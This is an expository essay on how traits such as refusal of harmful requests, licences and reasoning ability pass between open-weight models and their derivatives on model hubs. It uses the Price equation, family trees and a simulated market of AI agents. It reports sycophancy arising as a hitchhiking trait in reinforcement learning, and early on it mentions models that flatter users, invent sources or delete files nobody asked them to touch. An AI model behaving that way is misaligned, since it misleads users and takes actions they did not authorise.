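# Which traits spread among open-weight AI models: inheritance, selection and safety on model hubs

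## Open weights, model hubs and how models descend from one another

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Many people retrain these models on their own data, blend them with other models or compress them to run on cheaper machines. Many of them then publish the result, which others can alter in turn, so one release can end up with thousands of descendants. Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the largest website for sharing models, counted more than 113,000 descendants of Alibaba's Qwen models in a review of the previous year.

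Since models descend from other models, we can ask which traits are becoming more common and why, as a biologist would about a population of animals. A trait is any measurable property of a model, such as its size, its licence, the languages it handles or how often it refuses harmful requests. People may prefer models with a certain trait and build on those, or copying and retraining may shift the trait in one direction whether or not anybody wants that. To tell these causes apart, we need to know something about how people make one model out of another.

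### What the weights hold

A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, in which the weights are the multipliers. A model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, fills a file of roughly 15 GB. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the text in its training data. Whatever the model learns in the process, such as French, programming or a polite manner, is spread through that one file.

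Whoever has the file therefore has the whole model. A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can filter or log what users send and receive, block users or withdraw the model. None of that works once the weights are public, because people can run the model offline and the developer cannot recall the copies. A licence may forbid certain uses, but only a court can enforce it. Developers often keep the training data private, so outsiders can usually change an open-weight model much more easily than they could rebuild it.

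A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is also stored in its weights. The first and longest stage of training teaches a model to continue text of any kind, including instructions for making a weapon. Developers then write example conversations in which harmful requests are politely declined, and train the model to imitate them. They also have people or another model rate alternative replies, and adjust the weights to make the better-rated kind more likely. The model learns a tendency to decline requests that seem harmful, which later training can weaken. Refusal is only one part of alignment, which is the broader matter of whether a model behaves as its developers and users have good reason to want. A model could refuse every request for bomb-making instructions and still flatter its users, invent a source or, when it has control of a computer, delete files that nobody asked it to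 touch. One reason researchers measure refusal so often is that they only need to send a model a list of harmful requests and count the refusals.

### Hugging Face, and who will own it

Most of this sharing takes place on model hubs, websites where people publish and download models. Hugging Face is by far the largest. In 2025 it had 13 million users and a little over 2 million public models. By September 2026 it had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the chipmaker that agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

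Huang promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, published in late October. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Ownership matters to the spread of traits because a hub's owner decides which models to host, how search ranks them and what uploaders must disclose.

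### Ways of making a derivative

**Full fine-tuning** continues the training of an existing model, the parent, on new data. The maker picks example inputs *x* with wanted outputs *y*, and an optimizer changes the parent's weights a little at a time to increase the sum of log p(*y* | *x*), the log-probability that the model assigns to the wanted outputs. Every weight can change, but in practice they don't change much. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for comparing the weights of different models, cites earlier research in which full fine-tuning barely changed the direction of the parent's weights. The main drawback is the amount of memory needed. A common training set-up uses about 16 bytes for each weight, so training a 7-billion-weight model takes more than 100 GB, several times what running it takes.

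**Adapters** are small add-ons trained while the parent's weights stay fixed, which avoids most of that cost. In the most popular kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the child replaces a table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds almost 17 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. A single gaming graphics card is often enough for the training. The maker can publish the add-on alone, to be used with the parent, or add *BA* to *W* and publish a complete model. The method has largely taken over in image generation. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that adapters were used in about half of the models built on an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion,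 and in the overwhelming majority of those built on its newer rival Flux.

A **merge** combines the weights of two or more models with no further training. The simplest method is to average them. Another, task arithmetic, starts from the weights *B* of a shared ancestor and computes *B* + λ₁(*W*₁ − *B*) + λ₂(*W*₂ − *B*), with another term for each additional parent. Each bracket is the change that fine-tuning made to one parent, and its λ sets how much of that change to keep. Merging needs no training data and very little computation, but the parents' weights must line up, which in practice means the parents must be related. Bin Adil and Aamir put the cosine similarity between typical merge parents at 0.99 or more, where 1 means the weights point in exactly the same direction. Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times as common in language work as in computer vision.

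A **quantized copy** stores the same weights at lower precision, for instance about 4 bits each instead of 16. Making one takes an ordinary computer and little or no training. The copy is smaller, so more people can run it. Mistral-7B, a French model of the size in the example above, shrinks to 4.4 GB, which fits on a laptop. Bin Adil and Aamir unpacked samples from such a copy and found that their cosine similarity was 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The copy is very nearly the same as the original, though the rounding can still change some replies.

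**Distillation** differs from the other methods because no weights pass from one model to the other. The maker collects replies from a "teacher" model and trains a "student" on them, paying for the replies and the training run. The teacher can have a completely different design, or be a closed model that the maker can only reach over the internet. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who makes and uses open models, follows the usual definition and counts a model as derived only if it takes over another model's weights. By that definition a student doesn't descend from its teacher, even if it has copied the teacher's good and bad habits. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. Much of their behaviour comes from R1, but they count as descendants of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's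 Llama because they took over those models' weights.

### A family tree: IBM's granite-3.1

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, gathered the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and joined them up into family trees. One of their examples begins with granite-3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members: IBM's model and 146 derivatives. IBM's model is the base model, the root of the tree. (Some researchers reserve that term for a model that has had only the first stage of training. In talk of family trees it means the root, whatever training it has had.)

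Developers made eighteen of the derivatives directly from IBM's weights. These are the children of granite-3.1 and siblings of one another. Five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, and one has many more than the other. The tree spanned five generations when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, and it may have grown since.

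Of the 146 derivatives, eighteen are direct children of IBM's model, and the other 128 all descend from it through just two fine-tunes. If the makers of those two fine-tunes changed how the model responds to dangerous requests, deliberately or by accident, nearly nine-tenths of the family started from weights that carried the change. A few people's choices early in a lineage can therefore affect many later models, even when nobody downstream knows about them.

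The thirteen quantized copies had no descendants. That fits the hub as a whole, where Laufer and colleagues found adapters and quantized copies far less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants. For quantized copies, this is probably because people who want to train a model further usually start from the precise weights instead of the rounded ones. A quantized copy can therefore have a huge number of users but no descendants. Some families also run much deeper than IBM's, with a number of models on Hugging Face nearly 40 generations below their root.

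A merge has at least two parents, so a family that contains one is strictly a network rather than a tree. Laufer and colleagues found merges considerably rarer on the hub than other kinds of derivative, and left them out when comparing relatives.

### How a hub records descent

All these trees depend on what uploaders choose to enter. Each model on Hugging Face can have a model card, a text file that describes the model and its limits, with a block of structured fields at the top. In the base_model field, uploaders can name the model they started from, or list several models for a merge. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the site then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy, unless the uploader sets this by hand.

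Despite its name, the field often holds the immediate parent rather than the root. A researcher who wants the whole tree has to follow the entries upward one step at a time, and a single blank makes everything below it look like a separate family. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent, and Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* makes clear that uploaders don't have to provide a card. Some of the models without a named parent must be true roots, but nobody knows how many.

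Estimates of how many models have cards also differ. Horwitz and colleagues put the share of models without one at over 50% in one passage and over 60% in another, whereas Laufer and colleagues, a few months later, found cards for 67% of models. Part of the gap may come from what counts as a card, since the shortest one in the later dataset is eleven characters long. Some of the missing information is recorded elsewhere. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) gives examples of models whose parent is listed only in the card's fields, and others whose parent is listed only in a technical configuration file.

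Few people seem to trace a model's ancestry very far. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. The true shares could well be lower, because about one in fourteen of the invited publishers and one in nineteen of the invited users replied, and people who answer a survey about documentation probably care about it more than most.

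What uploaders do enter may be wrong. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that no mechanism exists to verify the entries. In a July 2025 dispute over ancestry, an anonymous group published statistics that suggested Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from one of Alibaba's. Huawei denied it, and no neutral party was in a position to rerun the analysis. The field was also never meant to record some kinds of descent. Uploaders of a distilled model need not list its teacher. Developers also tend to release a model in several sizes, and each size often counts as a separate root, however similar its training. Laufer and colleagues accordingly treat two sizes of the same Qwen release as unrelated.

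Researchers are trying to work out descent from the models themselves. The tool that Bin Adil and Aamir built picked the right parent for all 13 derivatives in its test. The method of Ogawa and colleagues needs no access to the weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and the method checks for this increase in other models, because the model's descendants inherit it. On 25 small family trees that the researchers created, the method found the correct parent 74% of the time when tested with the actual training examples, compared with 17% or less for guessing. These are good results, but the two tests together covered only about two hundred models, and the hub has 3 million. For now, nearly everything known about inheritance on Hugging Face comes from the minority of models whose makers filled in the field that names the parent. Some makers have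 a good reason to leave it blank, such as having broken the parent's licence.

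## When a trait spreads by selection and when by biased copying

Suppose every uploader named the right parent and someone had tested how often every model on Hugging Face refuses harmful requests. If average refusal had dropped over the past year, we still wouldn't know whether the drop came from which parents people chose or how they retrained them. To reverse it, we would need to know which to change. Biologists have had a way to separate the two causes since 1970, and it works for model hubs with a few adjustments.

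### Three conditions for selection

Natural selection needs variation, heredity and differential reproduction. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out these three conditions in a list that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) wrote that individuals differ from one another, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents who contribute a lot to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too. His 1985 version, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, has a simpler condition on inheritance: offspring resemble their parents.

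Hugging Face meets all three conditions. Its models vary, with 162 kinds of licence alone in the count by Laufer and colleagues. Heredity is well measured for one trait, the ability to take images as well as text. Cebrian (2026) measured it in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, using the records that Laufer and colleagues had collected. Of the fine-tunes whose parent had a vision-language label, 65.9% had one too (1,005 of 1,526), compared with 0.218% of those whose parent had a text-generation label (50 of 22,928). The labels are rough. For instance, fourteen quantized copies of text models have a vision-language label, although storing a model at lower precision can't enable it to process images. But mislabelling on that scale could hardly produce a three-hundredfold difference.

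Reproduction is very unequal, as IBM's granite-3.1 family showed. In Cebrian's data, one document-reading model from the South Korean company Naver was the parent in 28% of the cases where someone fine-tuned a vision-language model into another, and the top three parents accounted for 49%.

Lewontin pointed out that the conditions for selection specify no mechanism of inheritance, so they can apply to files copied from a website as well as to genes. They also don't require scarcity. The proportions of two bacterial strains will change if one divides faster, even when both have more broth than they can use. A model hub is similar, since nobody has to delete an old model to make room for a new one.

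*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that whole trained models can meet the three conditions, but it equates a model's fitness with its performance on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability. It seems better to define fitness as the number of descendants, so that we can test whether benchmark scores are related to it instead of assuming that they are. The arithmetic below doesn't depend on whether AI models evolve in a properly Darwinian way, which philosophers and biologists dispute.

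### The Price equation

Meeting the conditions shows that selection can happen on a hub, but not that it caused any particular change. We need George Price's equation to show that it did. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation using only averages.

In a set of parent models, parent *i* has a trait value *zᵢ*, such as its refusal rate, and *wᵢ* descendants. The descendants' average trait value is *zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ*, so Δ*zᵢ* is the difference that copying and retraining made. E and a bar over a letter both mean an average over the parents, so *z̄* is the parents' average trait value and *w̄* is their average number of descendants.

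1. Parent *i* supplies *wᵢ* of the descendants, so it counts *wᵢ* times in their average. The average trait among all descendants is therefore E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)) / *w̄*.
2. Subtract the parents' average to get the change: Δ*z̄* = E(*wz*)/*w̄* − *z̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.
3. The covariance of *w* and *z*, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is by definition E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄*. Dividing it by *w̄* gives E(*wz*)/*w̄* − *z̄*, which is the first part of the expression in step 2.

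Putting the covariance in its place gives the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The covariance term is **selection**. It is positive when models with more of the trait have more descendants, and negative when they have fewer. It is zero if all the models have the same amount of the trait or the same number of descendants, which is why Lewontin's list includes variation and differential reproduction. The other term, **transmission**, is the average difference between descendants and their parents, weighted by how many descendants each parent has. Copying errors that go in all directions roughly cancel out and leave this term near zero, but descendants may also differ from their parents in a consistent direction, which is called transmission bias, or biased copying.

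A merge has two or more parents, so it doesn't fit this bookkeeping. The simplest fix is to split each merge among its parents, so that a merge of two models counts as half a descendant of each.

### A worked example

In an invented population of four models, three are ordinary and the fourth is uncensored, meaning that someone has deliberately altered it to refuse few or no requests.

| Parent | Refuses | Children | Children refuse |
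|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model A | 90% | 2 | 70% |
| Ordinary model B | 90% | 2 | 70% |
| Ordinary model C | 90% | 2 | 70% |
| Uncensored model | 10% | 6 | 10% |

The parents' average refusal rate is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.70. Of the twelve children, six refuse 70% of harmful requests and six refuse 10%, so their average is 0.40, which is 0.30 lower than the parents'.

The average number of children is 3. The average of *w* times *z* is (1.8 + 1.8 + 1.8 + 0.6)/4 = 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 3 × 0.70 = −0.6, and the selection term is −0.6/3 = −0.20. Each ordinary model has two children that refuse 0.2 less than it does, and the uncensored model's children match their parent. The average of *w* times Δ*z* is therefore (−0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0)/4 = −0.3, and the transmission term is −0.3/3 = −0.10.

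We can check this without the formula. If every child had copied its parent exactly, six would have a refusal rate of 0.90 and six a rate of 0.10, for an average of 0.50. The fall from 0.70 to 0.50 is therefore due only to differences in how many children each parent had. The rest of the fall, from 0.50 to 0.40, happened because retraining lowered the average refusal rate of the ordinary models' children.

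The split between selection and transmission depends on how the two terms are defined. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* defines selection as the covariance between a parent's fitness and its offspring's trait, and transmission as a plain average over parents, however many offspring each has. For our four models, that version gives −0.15 for each term. The total is the same, but the plain average gives more weight to the ordinary models, which lost refusal and had few offspring. Anyone who reports that selection accounts for two-thirds of a change should state which version they used.

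### Three histories behind one trend

Biologists can often ignore the transmission term because, as Nettle (2020) explains in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA encodes. Apart from special cases, the term is about zero, so a steady trend implies selection. A steady trend in human culture need not imply selection, because people forget, simplify and improve what they learn, often in the same direction.

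Nettle demonstrated the problem with simulated populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learned from five earlier ones. In the first simulation, singers with simple, predictable songs attracted more learners, who copied them faithfully on average. In the second, learners picked their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, the most elaborate singers had prestige and attracted the most learners, but the learners simplified so much that songs still became simpler. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical. Somebody who saw only the trend would probably conclude that people preferred simple songs in all three simulations, which is true only in the first.

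Any of these histories could also explain a fall in average refusal on a hub. The case where selection and copying have opposite effects is particularly awkward for safety. Even if people prefer to build on models that refuse properly, average refusal could still fall if ordinary retraining removes more of it in each generation than their preference restores.

Biased copying is likely on a hub because people fine-tune a model in order to change it, and many want similar changes or use the same tools. Laufer and colleagues found a sign of this in the descriptive fields attached to models, such as licences, languages and tags. Siblings were more alike in these fields than parent and child. If each child departed from its parent at random, two siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent, because each would have its own set of changes. The children must therefore tend to change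 in the same direction. Some of the shared changes may come from software that fills in the same fields for everyone. The comparison doesn't cover behaviour such as refusal, which may not change in the same way.

Copying can also be biased when nobody wants a change. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, trained an image generator on handwritten digits, then trained each new generator on the previous one's output. Within fifteen generations, the generators went from thirty distinct kinds of image to one. When about 10% of each generation's training data was real, all thirty survived. Part of the loss was due to chance, because each generation learns from a limited sample that can miss rare kinds. Biologists call this drift. But this generator also produced common kinds even more often, so it lost variety faster than drift alone would predict. Networks that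 generate sequences had the opposite bias and lost variety more slowly. The experiment shows that the direction of a copying bias can depend on the kind of network, but its rates don't apply to most derivatives on Hugging Face, which inherit a parent's weights instead of learning from its output.

### Causes, luck and the next step

The Price equation defines selection and transmission precisely enough for us to measure them, which the everyday meanings of the words do not. Some critics think the equation is useless because it is true by definition. One group compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know.

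The decomposition doesn't identify causes, however. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, describes this kind of decomposition as "purely a description of change with no explicit causal meaning" until somebody adds assumptions. In the worked example, selection lowered refusal by 0.20. People may have chosen the uncensored model because it never refuses, or because it was small, wrote good fiction or came out in a week when nothing else did. The covariance is the same whatever the reason. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, which applied the equation to online communities, also warns that the equation provides no direct causal inferences.

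Luck can look like selection too. With only four parents, one enthusiast who makes four extra models from the same parent can produce a sizeable covariance. As a remedy, Gardner describes replacing the number of offspring a parent actually had with its expected number, averaged over everything that might have happened. On a hub, that would require a statistical model of how people choose parents. Since a handful of parents have most of the offspring, the effective sample is much smaller than the millions of models on the site.

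The equation also doesn't predict anything beyond the step we have measured. In the example, half of the twelve children refuse 70% of harmful requests and the other half, the uncensored ones, refuse 10%. If the uncensored models again have six children each and the others two, and retraining again lowers the others' refusal rate by 20 percentage points, the average falls to 20%. If tastes change and every model has three children that copy it exactly, the average stays at 40%. Our calculations are consistent with both outcomes. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* points out that we can predict further steps in some simple cases, such as a population with only two types, but even then we have to know how each type will reproduce.

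### Generations on a site where models don't die

In the worked example the children replaced their parents, but on a hub a parent usually stays online next to its children, and somebody may make another child from it three years later. Different branches of a family also grow at different speeds, so the third generation of one family may be older than the first generation of another.

In practice, we can compare two dates instead of two generations. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* counts an individual that survives to the later date as one of its own offspring. If the four parents in our example stay online, there are sixteen models at the later date and average refusal is 0.475 instead of 0.40. Each ordinary model now has three descendants, counting itself, and the uncensored one has seven. Selection is −0.15 and transmission is −0.075. Both are closer to zero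 than before because the later population now includes the four parents, which haven't changed.

Short intervals between the dates are also safer, if the records are good enough. Over a few weeks, most new models will be direct children of models that were there at the start. Over several years there will be grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and the difference between a starting model and its descendants will include several rounds of retraining and any selection among those descendants. If people keep choosing the least cautious grandchild to build on, the effect will appear as transmission in a calculation with widely spaced dates.

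The standard equation also has no place for new base models, which have no parent on the hub. A biologist would treat them as immigrants, and *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, 2009) presents a broader equation that covers migration. If developers release four new base models that refuse 90% of harmful requests, adding them to our sixteen models raises average refusal from 0.475 to 0.56, even though nobody's preferences or retraining methods have changed. About 60% of vision-language models in Cebrian's data had no recorded parent, but the share of immigrants is probably lower because some models with parents have blank parent fields.

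### Hitchhiking

From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, November 2026) uses the case to introduce a similar effect in AI.

They study reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a question, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more probable. They define a hitchhiker as a trait that the reward function doesn't explicitly target, but that becomes more or less common because training shifts probability towards or away from the answers that have it. In one of their simulations, the reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality. A trait with no effect on the reward became more common if good answers had it more often than bad ones,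 and less common if they had it less often. In some of their runs with a small language model, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) increased although only correct arithmetic was rewarded.

Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation to keep track of this, but their population is the possible answers of one model. The fitness of an answer is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A sycophantic answer is sycophantic whichever version of the model produces it, so for traits like this the transmission term is exactly zero and selection accounts for all of the change. On a hub, the population is made up of whole models, whose descendants can differ from them, so both terms matter. Like Gardner, they present the equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast future ones.

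Hitchhiking among whole models works by the same arithmetic. Suppose that the uncensored model in our example is also the only one of the four that handles Korean, that all its children handle Korean too, and that people copied it only because it doesn't refuse. The share of models that handle Korean then rises from a quarter to a half, although nobody copied the model for its Korean. If people had copied it for its Korean instead, low refusal would be the hitchhiker.

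A formula for several traits at once shows what we would need in order to tell these apart. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, writes selection as the traits' variances and covariances multiplied by a set of slopes. For two traits, with *z*₁ for refusal and *z*₂ for Korean, the change in average refusal due to selection is

Var(*z*₁) *f*₁ + Cov(*z*₁, *z*₂) *f*₂

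where *f*₁ is the slope of relative fitness (a model's descendants divided by the average number) on refusal among models equally good at Korean, and *f*₂ is the slope on Korean among models that refuse equally often. The part with *f*₁ is selection on refusal itself. The part with *f*₂ is hitchhiking. In our example no calculation can separate them, because the one model that handles Korean is also the one that hardly refuses. We would need some models with one trait and not the other. We would also need to have measured the right traits, since a preference for something we left out will distort both slopes. This is harder on a hub than in reinforcement learning, where somebody has written the reward function down and anyone with access can read what it targets.

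### A simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) describes the clearest demonstration of these effects in a population of AI agents. Each run of the experiment had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. In every round, each agent had to multiply and subtract five-digit numbers.

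Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid no fines but was charged 1 unit for every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the researchers randomly picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model about the payment rules, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't have been deliberately trying to avoid bankruptcy.

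The researchers also ran a neutral condition without money, to see what the rewriting did by itself. In each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. This keeps variation and heredity but removes any link between an agent's traits and how often it is copied. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
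|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The two markets began with similar pressure. At the start, an average agent lost about 215 units a round in the market with fines, where breaking even takes 80% accuracy, and about 209 in the market with a token charge. Accuracy then moved in opposite directions in the two markets. Prompts in the market with fines came to include lines such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the market with a token charge included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

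Accuracy collapsed under the token charge through hitchhiking. That market did not penalise correct answers, but agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, so a charge on tokens also lowered accuracy. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was about as strong in the neutral condition as in the markets.

The experiment is especially useful here because of its neutral condition, in which accuracy rose by 29 percentage points with no selection at all. With only ten runs, the rise wasn't statistically significant, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out some bias in the rewriting. Such a bias seems quite likely, because a language model asked to vary a short prompt will tend to add instructions, and more instructions probably lead to more careful work. The rewriting probably explains less than half of the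 57-point rise in the market with fines. The neutral rise was about half as large, but the neutral condition replaced nearly three times as many agents per round, which gave any bias more chances to build up. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines than in the neutral condition (p = 0.041 after correction for multiple tests), but the difference in token use could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

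The runs with a token charge give stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy and token use both ended far below their levels in the neutral condition. If the rewriting does favour longer and more accurate work, selection outweighed that bias, whereas in Nettle's case of the prestigious singers the copying bias outweighed selection. Selection also reduced the number of families. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

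The simulation partly resembles a hub. In both, somebody copies the variants that seem to do well, copying introduces changes, and related traits change together even if nobody is watching them. But the agents inherited a paragraph of instructions, while derivatives on a hub inherit weights. A rewritten prompt can change an agent completely in one step, but it can't remove anything from the underlying model. The losers in the simulation disappeared, whereas an unpopular model can stay on Hugging Face for years. The researchers also imposed a single selection pressure, while thousands of people choose base models for various reasons, including size, licence, reputation and habit. The experiment shows that selection on one trait can ruin another within 25 rounds, but not how strong selection is on a hub or which traits it acts on.

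A hub also has no neutral condition, since nobody can rerun 2025 with people choosing their base models at random. The nearest substitute is to give parent models and their children the same test and compare the results. This directly measures the effect of copying and retraining, regardless of why people chose those parents.

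## What derivative models inherit from their parents

The largest comparison of parent models with their children used metadata, the structured text that lists a model's licence, task, languages, software library and other tags. Laufer and colleagues treated this metadata as each model's DNA and measured how much of it related models on Hugging Face shared. Metadata is easy to collect for 1.86 million models, but it only describes them. Models pass on their abilities and behaviour through their weights, and researchers have tested these traits in far fewer models.

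### Labels as genes

To compare models, Laufer and colleagues turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for every common word or pair of words. The number is high if the term is frequent in that model's metadata and rare elsewhere, so sharing an unusual tag raises two models' similarity more than sharing the tag for English. The similarity between two models is the cosine between their lists, which is 1 if the terms occur in the same proportions and 0 if the models have no terms in common. The researchers also tried plain word counts and the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, and they applied all three measures to the model cards as well. All six combinations of measure and text showed the same general pattern.

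The study sampled relatives from trees of fine-tunes, leaving out adapters, quantized copies and merges. Members of a family were far more alike than two models picked at random, and similarity generally fell with the number of steps between them. In most comparisons, being in the same generation mattered even more than the number of steps. Siblings were more alike than parent and child, which suggests, as the previous section explained, that children tend to change in the same direction.

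That sibling result may be somewhat inflated. A fine-tune's tags include its parent's name, so siblings share a tag that their parent lacks, unless the researchers removed it first. The result also depends heavily on a few very popular parents. A model with 500 children supplies 124,750 pairs of siblings, compared with one pair for a model with two children. The data contain about 191,000 links between a parent and a fine-tune, and about 120 million pairs of siblings. If every parent had ten children, the same number of links would produce fewer than a million pairs. The result may therefore mostly describe the children of a few famous models, rather than families in general. Many of the people who made those children probably followed the same tutorials and used the same tools.

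### How the labels drift

Laufer and colleagues also tracked individual traits from parent to child, and found that the licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 cases. For each pair of licences, they drew an arrow in the direction of the more common change, then looked for the ordering of the 20 most common licences that agreed with the most arrows. The best ordering agreed with 132 of the 140 arrows (94%) and 84% of the individual changes. Any ordering or its reverse will agree with at least half the arrows, but if the changes went in random directions, even the best ordering wouldn't come close to 94%.

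Google's Gemma licence comes first in this ordering, and most of Meta's Llama licences are near the top. Apache 2.0, the GPL and several Creative Commons licences come further down. Licences therefore tend to become more permissive from parent to child, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Gemma's licence requires anyone distributing a derivative to include a copy of the agreement and prohibits uses such as sexual chatbots. But uploaders of its derivatives most often replace it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts what people use a model for.

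The task label changed in 23% of inheritances, and 95% of those changes fitted one ordering, from basic tasks such as filling in a missing word, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Base models often list many languages, while their derivatives list one or a few, usually including English. Derivatives' model cards were about 5,000 characters shorter than their parents', or roughly half as long. About 30% of derivatives had a card containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

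The drift towards English partly reflects how Laufer and colleagues count language changes. When a child drops a language, they record a change from that language to every language the child lists. If a base model lists English and 29 other languages and its child lists only English, they record 29 changes towards English, even though the base model already listed it. The child may still handle many of the other 29, because a short round of training on English text doesn't usually erase a model's ability to use other languages.

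Laufer and colleagues suggest that these drifts reveal two environmental pressures, a preference for openness that outweighs the fear of legal enforcement and a large market for English-language products. These explanations could be right, but the drifts are weak evidence for them. Each drift compares children with their own parents, so it measures what the Price equation calls transmission. To detect selection, we would need to know whether models with permissive licences have more children than models with restrictive ones. Uploaders may relax a licence because users want them to, or without thinking about it. If a popular training tool wrote "apache-2.0" into every model card it generated, licences across the hub would become more permissive without anyone preferring openness.

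There is direct evidence that tools influence model cards. Laufer and colleagues found the "automatically generated" wording only in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, and they attribute it to the software people use to make those models. They also warn that changes to Hugging Face's own forms can look like changes in the models. Checking whether the relaxed licences are concentrated among uploads from one or two tools could show whether tools also contribute to the licence drift. The task drift can probably be explained without market pressure or software defaults. People turn general language models into classifiers because they need classifiers, and few have reason to do the reverse.

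### How well ancestry predicts ability

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) examines how well models reason, which none of these labels shows. It uses results for 2,934 models on about 21,000 questions from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which put thousands of models through the same six benchmarks. Its simplest method predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly by averaging the results of its close relatives, such as the model it was fine-tuned from. The correlation between predicted and actual scores shows how well ancestry alone predicts a model's performance.

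Across 200 test models of all kinds, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Some of that correlation comes from size, because fine-tuning a large model produces another large model, and large models usually score higher. To remove the effect of size, Tamura and colleagues ran the same test within a family of 143 models descended from Qwen2.5-7B, of which 81 were merges. On the 18 models held back for testing, the overall correlation was 0.37. It was 0.61 on MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems, and 0.43 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but only 0.18 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit.

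Tamura and colleagues conclude that specialised knowledge and complex reasoning stay close to the parent's level, while instruction-following changes a lot. This is plausible, because people often fine-tune a model to change how it responds and seldom have enough data to teach it a new science. But with only 18 models, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.37 runs from about −0.12 to 0.71. In the test with 200 models, ancestry predicted instruction-following (0.373) almost exactly as well as it predicted performance on the long reasoning problems (0.379), so the contrast may not be general.

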